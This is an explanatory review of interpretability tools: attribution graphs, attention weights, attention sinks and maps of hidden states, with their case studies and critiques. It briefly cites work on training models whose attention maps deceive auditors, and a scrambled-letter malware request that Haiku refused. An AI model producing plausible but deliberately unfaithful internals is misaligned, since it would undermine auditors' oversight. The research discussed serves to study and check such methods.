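Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so a program prunes the graph. It multiplies the shares along every path to the output, adds up the results for each node, and keeps the nodes with the highest totals. If "Dallas" provides 0.67 of the input to "Texas", and "Texas" provides half the input to the answer, that path counts for 0.67 × 0.5, or about 0.33. For one prompt about an acronym, the default setting left 55 nodes and a looser setting left 236. The completeness score, which measures how much of the input to the important nodes the graph accounts for, was 0.70 with the default setting and 0.87 with the looser one.

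A person then explores the graph in an interactive display and groups related features. In another acronym prompt, three features active on the word "Digital" responded to different spellings and uses of the word. Only its first letter mattered for the acronym, so the researchers grouped all three. They tried to automate the grouping, but no method could produce all the groups they needed.

The graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about the original. To test it, the researchers change a group of features in the original model and check whether later features and the output change as the graph predicts.

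### The capital of the state containing Dallas

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. In one example, the model completed the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The paper examined whether the model first identifies the state and then its capital, or has memorised a link between Dallas and Austin.

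In the graph, "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, which combined with features for naming a capital to promote "Austin". "Dallas" also connected directly to "Austin".

Suppressing "Dallas" weakened "Texas" but left the features for naming a capital mostly unchanged, as expected if the two-step route is real. The model then named other state capitals. When the researchers suppressed the features for naming a capital, it gave answers that were not capitals. They had fixed the labels and groups before measuring these effects, so they could not adjust them to fit the results.

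They also ran the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and found a matching graph with "California" in the middle. When they suppressed the "Texas" features in the Dallas prompt and activated the "California" ones, the model answered "Sacramento".

This swap is the best evidence in the study. Suppressing a feature can disrupt a model in many ways, but disruption alone would be unlikely to make it output the capital of the state the researchers had inserted. The change in output also matters because, as Lindsey and colleagues explain, their procedure guarantees some of the predicted effects on features, so those effects can't count as independent confirmation.

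The experiment does not show how much of the answer normally comes from the two-step route, because there is also a shortcut. The researchers also made large changes, setting features to a negative multiple of their normal activation rather than to zero. Swapping in places that are not US states sometimes required even larger changes.

### Planning a rhyme

In the second case study, Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku for a rhyming couplet and gave it the first line, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Because the model writes one token at a time, the researchers expected it to choose the rhyme only when it reached the last word.

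In the graph for "rabbit", however, many of the important features were active on the newline, the token that separates the two lines. Features for the sound of "grab it" activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" there, before the model had written any of the second line. The researchers now predicted that changing these features at the newline would change both the second line's ending and the words leading up to it.

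At each token position in turn, the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" and "habit" features and activated a "green" feature taken from another poem. Only the change at the newline affected the last word. They also computed a graph for the word "like" in the middle of the line and found that "rabbit" features promoted features for comparisons. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different transition that led to "habit".

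To see whether this worked elsewhere, they inserted "rabbit" or "green" into a random sample of 25 poems. The model ended its line with the inserted word in 70% of cases. For example, after "The silver moon casts its gentle light", it wrote "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit". The line makes sense but no longer rhymes, so the inserted word evidently overrode the rhyme scheme. One of the printed successes ends in "hare", which suggests that the count was slightly too high.

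The display was clearly useful here because it contradicted what the researchers expected and showed them which token to test. They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated, so it is less certain how often Haiku plans. In the other poems, the model may not plan, or the transcoder may lack the relevant features.

### How often the method works

Lindsey and colleagues say that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They published only successes, which they call a biased sample that shows certain mechanisms exist in certain contexts. They say that even in the successful cases, the findings cover a small fraction of what the model does.

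The developers' estimate that the method works about a quarter of the time is unusually frank, and it helps readers judge the case studies. Graphs that fail to explain other answers do not weaken the Sacramento result, because it was tested on the original model. But a researcher with a new question should expect the method to fail more often than it works. Other researchers may succeed even less often than the developers, who are probably better at reading these graphs than anyone else.

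### The same couplet in an open model

Researchers outside Anthropic cannot inspect Haiku, but they can run similar studies on models with public parameters. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) describes two tools for doing so. Neuronpedia is a website for browsing graphs and features of selected models, and circuit-tracer is an open-source library for computing the graphs.

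Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, gave the carrot couplet to Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. They used GemmaScope, a public collection of features for Gemma models. A feature had to meet two conditions to count as evidence of a plan:

- The later word is among the tokens that the feature promotes most.
- Suppressing the feature at an earlier position changes the next token and at least one word in between, and removes the later word from the output.

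Gemma completed the couplet with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". No group of features met both conditions. The features that promoted "habit" affected the output only at the last word, where cues about sound and compulsion ("had to grab") combined. Nainani and colleagues concluded that Gemma improvises the rhyme.

The test could detect a plan, since the same model passed it on some programming tasks. In one, suppressing a feature for a "2" that was due later made the model replace a correct formula with a wrong one. The negative result on the couplet is therefore informative, but it does not contradict the finding about Haiku, which is a different and more capable model. The feature sets also differ, with roughly 400,000 features for Gemma and 30 million for Haiku. If the smaller set lacks a planning feature, the test would give a negative result even if the model had a plan.

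*What's the plan?* (2026) gives some reason to expect models to differ. In the larger Gemma 2 9B, a feature for words that rhyme with "night" is also active on the newline after the first line of a couplet, but not on the newline after the second, where no rhyme is due. A similar feature in Llama 3.1 8B does not respond to the newline in this way.

### When changed words are not a plan

Hanna and Ameisen (2026) ran the most careful test of planning in open models in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, using circuit-tracer on Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Ameisen is the first author of *Circuit Tracing*, and Hanna did the work as part of an Anthropic fellowship, so the study is not an outside replication.

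To complete "Someone who handles financial records is" correctly, a model has to write "an" before "accountant", so it needs some information about the noun when it chooses the article. The largest model wrote "an" in more than 80% of the cases that required it, while the two smallest always wrote "a". The computation graphs contained "accountant" features that activated features for choosing the article.

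Hanna and Ameisen then tested this across the whole dataset. Setting the planning features to zero made models write "an" less reliably in examples they had got right. Multiplying the features by five in examples they had got wrong greatly improved the results, while multiplying random features did not. In both tests, the effect was almost entirely on "an", the rarer article.

Most of the "accountant" feature's effect on the token "an" passes through other features, as the graph had suggested. This was tested because the feature might instead promote "an" directly, without any planning. When the feature was changed again with all other features held fixed, so that it could act only directly, the effect was much weaker.

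For couplets, the researchers generated 985 first lines and replaced the rhyme features at the end of each line with those of a different rhyme. The 14-billion-parameter model then produced the new rhyme in about 40% of cases, compared with about 60% for its normal rhymes. The words leading up to the rhyme also changed, as they had in Haiku.

They also checked whether the new words prepared better for the new rhyme. They removed the last word from both the original line and the changed one, then had the model finish each while they steered it towards the new rhyme. It succeeded about equally often with both lines. The model represented a rhyme in advance but did not build the line around it. In a few couplets, the larger models had features for a specific upcoming word, and these seemed to prepare short phrases such as "in the night".

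In the Haiku study, Lindsey and colleagues took changes in the middle of a line as a sign that the model works backwards from the rhyme, but the Qwen results show that such changes can happen without any useful preparation. Some of the Haiku lines do look prepared, such as "And all the world is wet and green", but these are selected examples. Running the last-word test on Haiku would be a better way to check whether its lines prepare for the rhyme.

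Being able to read a rhyme from a hidden state does not show that the state controls the rhyme. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) tests for control by replacing the hidden state at a position with one from a run that targets another rhyme. It calls the position a causally active planning site only if the replacement redirects the output towards that other rhyme.

### InTraVisTo: reading and changing hidden states

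Training a transcoder takes a lot of compute, and many models don't have one. *InTraVisTo* (Brunello, Rigamonti and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that doesn't need one. Users choose a model, enter a prompt and see a grid with one column for each token and one row for each layer. Each cell contains a word that represents the hidden state for that token at that layer.

To find this word, the tool applies the model's own last step, in which an output matrix turns the final hidden state into a probability for each token. Early hidden states tend to be more readable with the input matrix, which turns tokens into vectors. At layer $l$ of $L$, the tool therefore mixes the two:

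$$W^{(l)}=\Big(1-\frac{l}{L}\Big)W_{in}^{T}+\frac{l}{L}\,W_{out}$$

At layer 8 of a 32-layer model, the mixture is three-quarters input matrix and one-quarter output matrix. Darker cells mean the displayed word has a higher probability.

A second view shows the flow of information as bands whose widths depend on the size of each update. If a feed-forward network adds a vector of length 1 to a hidden state of length 4, the network gets 1 / (1 + 4), or 20%, of the flow. A large update gets a wide band even if it is irrelevant to the answer.

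In the main example, Mistral 7B was asked to reverse 13843234 and wrote 43234381 instead of 43234831, swapping the 8 and the 3. In the grid, the probability of the wrong digit rose one layer later than that of the correct digits and stayed lower. Brunello and colleagues also found an 8 in the output of a feed-forward network near the top of the model, and suggested that the model had computed the right digit but failed to pass it on. In the flow view, that network contributed 1.7%, compared with at least 1.8% for the other parts of the layer, a difference too small to support much of a conclusion.

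The tool also lets users replace part of a hidden state with the vector of another token. When the researchers inserted an 8 before the error, the model wrote 432348313. The two digits were now in the right order, but the model added an extra 3 at the end, where it had previously stopped. Brunello and colleagues think the inserted vector disturbed the later tokens.

This is a good demonstration of the tool, but it doesn't establish why the model made the mistake. Inserting an 8 could make almost any model more likely to write an 8, whether or not it had lost one earlier. A simple control would be to insert a 5 at the same place. If the model then wrote a 5, the experiment would only show that the insertion is strong enough to determine the output. Brunello and colleagues describe a single reversed number and do not report how often a correct digit appears in the upper layers before such an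 error.

### Objections to features

The decomposition that produces features also limits their quality. Haiku's largest transcoder has a reconstruction error of about 22%, which the graph represents with error nodes. These may not matter much for ordinary prompts, but they did when Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a request for malware in scrambled capital letters. Haiku refused, but almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph could not show what led to the refusal. The researchers reply that error nodes at least make the missing part visible, and that larger transcoders reduce it.

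The graphs also treat attention weights as fixed, so they do not explain why the model attends to a particular word. When a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends with "Aunt", Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph links the earlier "Sally" to the prediction but does not show that the model attended to it because the word before it was also "Aunt". This matching is the main thing researchers had learned about induction heads. An older attention display combined with a test on repeated text is more useful than an attribution graph for explaining this kind of attention.

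Researchers can also mislabel features, even for simple addition. Ameisen and colleagues, for example, thought one feature represented sums ending in 5, but it responded to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. They could correct this by plotting its activation on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. Nobody can list every possible input for a feature that seems to represent refusal or planning, so similar mistakes would be much harder to notice.

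The set of features also depends on the size of the transcoder. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature active on all of them, but found none. Features became more specific as the transcoder grew. Grouping features by hand makes the graph readable again, but the groups reflect a person's judgement. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) describes a program that does the grouping and labelling, which would at least apply the same rule to every graph. It has been tried on 15 graphs from one model, and it does not use the position of features or the connections between them.

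A more basic worry is that the method might produce readable features from any network, even one with random parameters. Text contains regularities that a large enough set of features might pick up, whatever the model does with them. Fitting the same kind of transcoder to an untrained model would be a useful control, much like the mostly random BERT that Clark and colleagues used for attention. If its features were equally easy to label, readable labels would be weak evidence of what a trained model has learned. The result of the swap from Texas to California would still hold, since it depends on the effect of the features and not on how readable their labels are.

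Ameisen and colleagues tested more generally whether the graphs predict the effects of changing features in the original model. One feature's influence on another in the graph correlated at 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature from the original model. Predictions were reasonably good one layer after a change but much worse over many layers. In case studies, the researchers usually tried several layers and reported the one with the largest effect, which makes the graphs look more accurate than they are.

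A cross-layer transcoder can skip steps. On a prompt about capitals, a transcoder trained separately for each layer produced a chain of seven "Copenhagen" features, while the cross-layer version reduced them to features in the first layer. The shorter graph is easier to read, but it leaves out a loop in which "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" features strengthen each other, so it is wrong if the original model works that way.

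Some researchers trace neurons instead of learned features. *ADAG* (2026) describes a system that traces the most influential neurons, then groups and describes them automatically. This avoids a transcoder's reconstruction error, but each neuron may still have several meanings. Ameisen and colleagues found that transcoder features did better than neurons on every measure they compared, but they selected the neurons with a simple activation threshold. A fairer comparison would give both methods the same prompts and check which better predicts the effect of changing the model.

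## Whether attention weights and two-dimensional maps show what the model uses

Most of the case studies rely on attention weights or on two-dimensional maps of hidden states. Sceptics doubt that these show how a model reaches its answer. For attention weights, the argument runs as follows:

1. A finding from a display is useful only if it is true of the model's computation.
2. A token can have a large attention weight and little effect on the output.
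3. A pattern in the weights can therefore give people a false idea of how the model works.

The opening premise is too strong for some purposes. Researchers saw the matching-token pattern in BERTSum and used it to improve a small summariser, and that improvement would be real even if BERTSum itself made no use of the pattern. But someone who wants to explain a model's error or repair the model needs a finding that is true of that model. The disagreement is mostly about how often a large attention weight has little effect, and whether a user can tell when this happens.

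### Different weights, same prediction

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested the objection on film reviews, medical records, question answering and several other tasks. Their main model was a BiLSTM, a recurrent network that processes a text one word at a time in both directions. A single attention step then takes a weighted average of the hidden states, and the model bases its prediction on that average.

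Jain and Wallace reasoned that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of a word's importance. They used two such measures, the gradient and the change in the output after deleting the word, and compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. Attention's average agreement ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 with gradients and from 0.05 to 0.44 with deletion. Gradients and deletion generally agreed better with each other than with attention, although Jain and Wallace don't treat either as the truth.

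In a simpler network, where each word's vector contained information about that word alone, agreement with gradients rose to between 0.48 and 0.84. Jain and Wallace suspect that the BiLSTM's agreement was lower because each of its hidden states can contain information from the whole text. The same concern applies to transformers. After the first layer, the vector at the position of "waste" in a film review may contain information from many other words, so a dark cell over "waste" in layer 8 doesn't necessarily mean that the model is using that word.

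Jain and Wallace also tested whether different weights produce different predictions. They shuffled the weights of each text 100 times, leaving everything else unchanged, and the output often barely changed, even when one word had started with most of the weight. They then searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but changed the output by no more than 0.01 (0.05 for question answering), and found them for many texts. In one negative film review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the new ones highlighted "was", but the model's output stayed at 0.01. However, different weights did change the prediction for records of patients whom the model classified as diabetic, probably because these predictions depend on a few words.

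Wiegreffe and Pinter's *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019) found the weak correlations convincing but rejected the argument from alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had replaced the weights one text at a time, independently of the part of the model that computes them, so they had not shown that any trained model would produce such weights. Alternative weights are also easy to find when an average film review has 179 tokens and the model outputs a single number.

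Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests. In the simplest, they trained the BiLSTM with equal weights on all words. On two news datasets, F1 fell by less than 0.01, so the model barely needed attention there, and these datasets were unsuitable for testing whether attention weights show what the model uses. They also retrained the ordinary model from eight random starting points. The weights were similar each time on single sentences from film reviews but varied a great deal on records of patients without diabetes, which makes the alternative weights that Jain and Wallace found for those records less surprising.

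For another test they trained an adversary, a second BiLSTM that had to copy the original's predictions while using different weights:

$$\mathcal{L}=\text{TVD}(\hat{y}_a,\hat{y}_b)-\lambda\,\text{KL}(\alpha_a\,\|\,\alpha_b)$$

$\hat{y}$ stands for predictions and $\alpha$ for attention weights, while $a$ marks the adversary and $b$ the original. TVD is half the sum of the absolute differences between the predicted probabilities. KL measures how far the two sets of weights diverge, and $\lambda$ determines how strongly training rewards that divergence.

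Finally, they gave various sets of weights to a simple classifier that processes each word without access to its neighbours. The table shows F1 scores.

| Task | BiLSTM, learned weights | BiLSTM, equal weights | Word-by-word, equal weights | Word-by-word, BiLSTM's weights | Word-by-word, adversary's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.404 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Anaemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.873 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
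| Film review sentences | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.812 | 0.824 | 0.592 |
| Full film reviews | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.863 | 0.905 | 0.700 |

On all four tasks, some adversaries matched the original model's accuracy with substantially different weights, so Jain and Wallace's claim still holds in a weaker form. The word-by-word classifier mostly performed poorly with the adversary's weights, but it performed better with the original weights than with weights it learned itself. The original weights evidently pick out words that are informative on their own.

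The original BiLSTM's attention weights are therefore not arbitrary, but the word-by-word classifier is a different model, and its success doesn't show that the BiLSTM depended on the words with high weights. The comparison with the adversary is also a little unfair, because for the last column Wiegreffe and Pinter used adversaries with a higher $\lambda$ than the ones that had matched the original's accuracy. On diabetes, this adversary's own F1 was only 0.690.

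They conclude that the answer depends on what people want from an explanation. A *plausible* explanation makes sense to a person, while a *faithful* one describes what the model did. A developer looking for the cause of an error needs a faithful explanation, and one that is only plausible can mislead them. *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (2019) describes a way to train models to give chosen words little attention, and people found the resulting attention maps believable. Researchers who inspect their own model have little need to worry about deliberate deception, but an outside auditor might.

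Alternative weights are also easier to find for some tasks than for others. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that the trained-adversary method failed to find them for question answering or for judging whether one sentence follows from another. Both sides of the 2019 dispute tested recurrent networks with one attention step. The recurrent layers in such a network also pass information between words, so the model can often manage without attention. Transformers have no second way to pass information between words, but they have many partly redundant heads. Because of these differences, the 2019 results are a good reason to test transformers but can't replace those tests.

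### A large weight on a small vector

An attention head adds up vectors, so the size of each vector matters as well as its weight. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, write a head's output for token $i$ as

$$y_i=\sum_{j}\alpha_{i,j}\,f(x_j)$$

where $\alpha_{i,j}$ is the attention weight and $f(x_j)$ is the value vector of token $j$ after the head has converted it back to the size of a hidden state. They measure a token's contribution by the length of the whole product, $\|\alpha_{i,j}f(x_j)\|$. In this made-up example, a head updates "slept" and puts most of its weight on BERT's separator token.

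| Token | Attention weight | Vector $f(x)$ | Length of vector | Contribution | Length of contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0.05 | (0, 2) | 2 | (0, 0.1) | 0.1 |
| cat | 0.15 | (8, −6) | 10 | (1.2, −0.9) | 1.5 |
| separator | 0.80 | (0.6, 0.8) | 1 | (0.48, 0.64) | 0.8 |

An attention display would show the separator as dark and "cat" as almost white, although "cat" contributes nearly twice as much. Differences of this size do occur in BERT, where the vector lengths in one head ranged from 0.96 to 12.66.

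Kobayashi and colleagues applied the measure to BERT, using the same Wikipedia passages as Clark and colleagues. Separators had large weights but contributed little, because the tokens with the largest weights tended to have the shortest vectors. The rank correlation between weight and vector length was −0.69 for separators and −0.25 for commas and full stops. This supports the idea that attention to a separator means "do nothing".

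For other tokens the correlation was −0.06, and vector lengths within a head typically varied by about 22% around their average. Attention weights are therefore a rough but usable guide to which ordinary words a BERT head draws on, and they mislead most about separators. They also tend to overstate the contribution of very common words, which have short vectors in BERT.

Kobayashi and colleagues used cross-attention in a German-to-English translation model to match words in the two languages, then compared these matches with ones made by people. In the best layer, the error rate was 29.8% using attention weights and 25.0% using the lengths of the weighted vectors. The error rate for fast_align, an established alignment program, was 28.4%.

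How they read the rows made a bigger difference. Each row of cross-attention belongs to a step at which the decoder takes in one word and predicts the next. When they assigned each row to the predicted word instead of the word taken in, the best error rate with attention weights was 47.7%. Someone studying a translation model on a display, as the user of the 2023 interface did with OPUS-MT, could easily match a row to the neighbouring word by mistake.

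Tool builders could show lengths instead of weights with little extra work, and Elhage and colleagues did something similar in their displays of induction heads. Lengths don't fully show what the model uses, because contributions that point in opposite directions cancel out and later layers may not use what a head adds.

### Equally good models with different attention

*Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) studies Dyck languages, which consist of correctly nested brackets, such as "[()]", and are simple enough to analyse mathematically. The last unclosed bracket determines which closing bracket can come next. After "[()", for example, the last unclosed bracket is "[", so the only closing bracket allowed is "]". Earlier researchers had reported heads that attend to exactly the last unclosed bracket, a pattern that is easy to read.

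Wen and colleagues trained two-layer transformers with one head per layer on two types of brackets, nested up to four deep. The models chose the correct closing bracket at least 97% of the time, but most did not learn the readable pattern. Models that differed only in their random starting values also had different attention patterns.

To measure this, the researchers took a sequence of 16 brackets and added up the squared differences between two models' attention weights. The average over 40 random starts was 2.20, compared with 2.85 for purely random weights. It fell to 0.24 when the researchers fixed the first layer so that it passed on only each bracket's type and depth. The total doesn't show whether the models disagreed everywhere or in a few places, because two heads that put all their weight on different tokens in a single row already differ by 2.

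They also proved that a model can solve the task while spreading its attention evenly over all earlier tokens, and such models reached over 99% accuracy in practice. If each "(" adds a vector to the average and the matching ")" adds its opposite, completed pairs cancel and only the unclosed brackets remain. If the vectors also record depth, the feed-forward network can identify which of these brackets came last. An attention display of this model would be uniformly grey and would not show how the model works.

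This is good evidence against reading a model's method from its attention alone. A particular model may still use the patterns in its attention, since two models can solve a task in different ways and each depend on its own attention. Some of the variety may also come from imperfect learning, because the models did much worse on sequences of 400 to 500 brackets. Wen and colleagues accept that readable patterns can emerge. Their result makes the three patterns found in both BERTSum and RoBERTaSum more interesting, because two successful models need not share any.

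### Attention sinks

Researchers now use the term "attention sink" for a token that collects a lot of weight regardless of its meaning. BERT's separators and the first token in GPT-2 are early examples. Even a sink that contributes almost nothing affects the output, because it leaves less weight for other tokens. If the separator were removed from the example above, the weight on "cat" would rise from 0.15 to 0.75 and its contribution from 1.5 to 7.5. A display of contribution lengths wouldn't reveal this effect either.

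Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, came across the effect while working on long conversations. A language model stores the keys and values of earlier tokens so it doesn't have to recompute them. Keeping only the most recent tokens saves memory, but they found that models tend to fail as soon as the first tokens are discarded. When Llama 2 13B kept only the most recent 1,024 tokens of a long book, its perplexity was 5,158, compared with about 5 for a working model.

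To find out why, they plotted the attention scores of Llama 2 7B, averaged over 256 short sentences. In the first two layers, tokens mostly attended to recent tokens. In all the later layers, the heads attended heavily to the first token. This suggested keeping the first four tokens permanently along with the most recent 1,020, which lowered perplexity to 5.40. When they replaced those four tokens with line breaks, perplexity was 5.60, so the tokens' position matters far more than their meaning.

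StreamingLLM kept several families of models stable over texts of up to 4 million tokens. It ran up to 22.2 times as fast as the only workable alternative, which recomputes the recent window for every new token. The model still can't use anything that has dropped out of the window. The benefit varies between models. For Falcon 7B, keeping the first tokens reduced perplexity only from 17.90 to 12.12.

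This is one of the clearest cases of an attention plot leading to a practical improvement, but the plot is also easy to misread. The model doesn't treat the opening word as important to the text's meaning, yet removing that word from the store can ruin the output.

Xiao and colleagues attribute sinks to the softmax. The weights must sum to 1, so a head with nothing relevant to attend to must still put its weight somewhere, and the first token is convenient because every later token can attend to it. They tested this by training three small models: an ordinary one, one with a built-in empty token whose key and value were zero, and one with an extra learnable token at the start. The learnable token was enough by itself, giving a perplexity of 18.01. The empty token alone gave 19.90, and reaching 18.01 required some real first tokens as well. A sink may therefore do slightly more than absorb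 spare weight, though the empty token's fixed key could also explain the gap.

Later work has not settled the cause. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) traces sinks to the mask in decoder-only models, which stops the first token from receiving information from any other token. It suggests that sinks may even help by slowing the tokens' vectors from becoming more alike with each layer, but finds that definitive answers are lacking.

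*Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) describes two competing interpretations of attention sinks. A sink may be an empty position that heads attend to when they have no useful output to add, or it may be a position where the model stores information for later use. A gate that lets a head output nothing makes an empty position unnecessary. *BOS Summary* (2026) links sinks to extremely large activations in a few components of the hidden states, and also cites recent evidence that they contain global information that affects the model's output.

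Attention sinks aren't always at the start of the text. *Attention Sinks in Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (2026) found that the sinks in the translation model NLLB-200 are the language tag and punctuation marks, wherever these occur. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) reports that in language models that write by repeatedly revising a whole text, sinks move between revisions and fall on meaningless tokens with the shortest vectors.

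A tool that always hides the first token would therefore miss some sinks and, if the staging-area reading is right, also hide information that the model uses. One could distinguish the two readings by setting the sink's value vector to zero and leaving all the weights unchanged. If the sink is only a resting place, the output should hardly change.

### What a map of hidden states preserves

Two-dimensional maps inevitably distort distances. At most three points on a plane can all be equally far from one another, compared with 769 points in a space of 768 dimensions. An algorithm that places hundreds of hidden states on a plane therefore cannot preserve all the distances between them, which is why t-SNE and UMAP concentrate on preserving close neighbours.

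*A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025) reports that these two methods are the most suitable for finding clusters, and better than principal component analysis. It also warns against reading the distance between two clusters on the map as their distance in the original data. If "sport" lies closer to "business" than to "health" on a map of news topics, the model may not represent the topics that way.

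The settings affect how many clusters a person sees. In t-SNE, the exaggeration setting controls how strongly similar points attract each other. *Cluster and then Embed* (2025) describes earlier work in which small values gave more separate clusters and larger ones emphasised the connections between them. Two researchers using different settings could therefore plot the same hidden states and get distinct clusters in one map and a continuous band in the other.

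The clusters on a map can also be misleading. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (2025) shows that t-SNE can make clusters look more distinct than they are in the data. It also describes evidence that t-SNE can miss clear clusters in real datasets, even after reasonable tuning. A missing cluster is therefore weak evidence that the model fails to distinguish two kinds of text.

Users can check a map against the original distances. For each point $i$, they find the $k$ nearest neighbours among the full hidden states, $N_k(i)$, and the $k$ nearest on the map, $M_k(i)$, and compute the overlap:

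$$\text{recall}_k(i)=\frac{|N_k(i)\cap M_k(i)|}{k}$$

If a text's five nearest neighbours are A, B, C, D and E in the original space and A, B, F, G and H on the map, its recall is 2/5, or 0.4. A tool could colour the points by this score to show users which regions to distrust. The score covers only close neighbours, so checking a claim about two distant clusters requires directly comparing their distances in the original space.

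Distortion matters less when people use the map only to choose what to read. In the Yahoo Answers study, the researchers could confirm a suspected wrong label by reading the text. The main risk is that they overlooked other mislabelled texts because t-SNE had placed them inside a cluster.

Even a perfectly accurate map would not show whether the model uses the patterns in it. For example, hidden states might cluster by document length without the clustering affecting which topic the model predicts. A researcher could test this by shifting a hidden state from one cluster towards another and checking whether the prediction changes.

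### What importance scores and interventions add

Defenders of attention displays can reasonably reply that the weights are real parts of the computation. The model multiplies vectors by exactly these numbers. A projection, by contrast, is a picture that the model never uses. Many other visualisation tools depend on after-the-fact explanations with no guarantee of faithfulness, as Subramonyam and Hullman (2023) note in *Are We Closing the Loop Yet?*

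Tool builders also knew about the objection. The T3-Vis paper cites both sides of the 2019 dispute, and the tool shows attention patterns in the same view as importance scores. Of the six tools the paper compares, BertViz shows only attention, and only T3-Vis lets users remove heads. The patterns in BERTSum came from heads with high importance scores, so it's unlikely that all of these heads do nothing.

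That answers only part of the objection. An importance score can show that a head matters, but not that it matters because of the pattern a person has noticed. A head that links repeated words might help the summariser mainly through the weight it puts on other words. Removing the whole head removes both, so it can't show which one helped.

Changing the attention weights, as Vig and colleagues did in their gender-bias experiment, is a much better test because it directly addresses the objection that the weights may not show what the model uses.

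A similar test would settle whether BERTSum uses the links between repeated words. On several hundred articles, a researcher would zero the weights between different occurrences of the same word in every head that shows the pattern, so that none of these heads could compensate for the others. The freed weight should go to a separator, since spreading it over the remaining words would increase their influence. For comparison, the researcher would move the same amount of weight away from randomly chosen links in equally important heads. If BERTSum uses the pattern, cutting the links between repeated words should change its choice of sentences clearly more often than cutting random links.

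## Whether a pattern seen in a few examples holds elsewhere

People who browse a display see only a small number of texts. The search that led to the BERTSum patterns covered five examples per task. A pattern that fits all five may be a coincidence, or it may hold only for one kind of text. Cutting the links between repeated words on several hundred news articles would show whether BERTSum uses those links in news articles, but not what a model does with a novel or a court ruling.

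### One neuron, three meanings

In one well-known case, a convincing pattern changed completely when researchers switched to other texts. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) examined whether single neurons in BERT represent ideas that a person can recognise. A neuron here is one of the 768 numbers in the final hidden state of a marker token that BERT adds at the start of every input. The researchers ran the model on a large collection of sentences, chose a neuron, and read the ten sentences that gave it the highest values.

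Neuron 221 looked easy to interpret on questions from the website Quora, where the sentences that activated it most asked about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears. On Wikipedia passages, its top sentences began with dates and described events such as an air battle in September 1940. On sentences from online novels, they described characters taking something out of a pocket, coat or briefcase. Someone who looked at only one of these collections could have confidently given the neuron a label that failed on the others.

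To find out how common this was, Bolukbasi and colleagues used 624,712 sentences from four datasets: the Quora questions, the Wikipedia passages, a random sample of Wikipedia and the novels. Two annotators judged each set of ten sentences. They knew which dataset the sentences came from, but not whether they were top sentences or randomly selected. Some of the top sentences came from random directions, which are combinations of all 768 numbers with random weights.

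| Type of sentences | Sets | Both annotators found a pattern | Annotators disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top sentences for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% |
| Top sentences for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 38% |

The random directions, the most important control here, produced readable patterns as often as the neurons did, so a readable set of top sentences is no evidence that a neuron has a special role. The bottom row shows that people find patterns easily, since at least one annotator saw one in about half of the random sets. The most cautious annotator reported 0.56 patterns per set and the most generous reported 1.6.

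Neurons had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four datasets, but a neuron with one consistent meaning should have had only one. The exact average is uncertain because it may come from fewer than 25 neurons. The counts for the separate datasets add up to 25, which suggests that the researchers counted sets of sentences rather than neurons.

### Why almost any direction looks meaningful

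Bolukbasi and colleagues explain the illusion mainly by the geometry of BERT's hidden states. Each dataset occupies its own region, and a simple linear classifier could tell most of the datasets apart with high accuracy. A neuron's top sentences in two datasets can therefore give the neuron similar values and still lie far apart. In this made-up example, each hidden state has two numbers and the direction is (0.6, 0.8).

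| Sentence | Dataset | Hidden state | Value along the direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question about a song | Quora | (5, 1) | 3.8 |
| Question about algebra | Quora | (1, 2) | 2.2 |
| Sentence that begins with a date | Wikipedia | (1, 4) | 3.8 |
| Sentence about a town's population | Wikipedia | (−2, 3) | 1.2 |

The song question and the dated sentence both score 3.8, although they are five units apart. Someone who saw only the Quora questions would think the direction represented songs, and someone who saw only the Wikipedia sentences would think it represented dates.

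This explains why the pattern changes between datasets, but not why there is a pattern at all. Bolukbasi and colleagues point out that BERT places similar sentences close together. The sentences furthest along any direction often come from the same small neighbourhood, so they resemble one another even if the direction represents nothing. Consistent with this, when annotators had found a pattern, the top sentences were more similar to their nearest neighbours in the full space than when they had not.

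A few unusual sentences also appeared repeatedly. The 1% of Quora questions that lay furthest from the others accounted for 48% of all top-ten places. The illusion persisted when the researchers removed these questions, so they were not its main cause.

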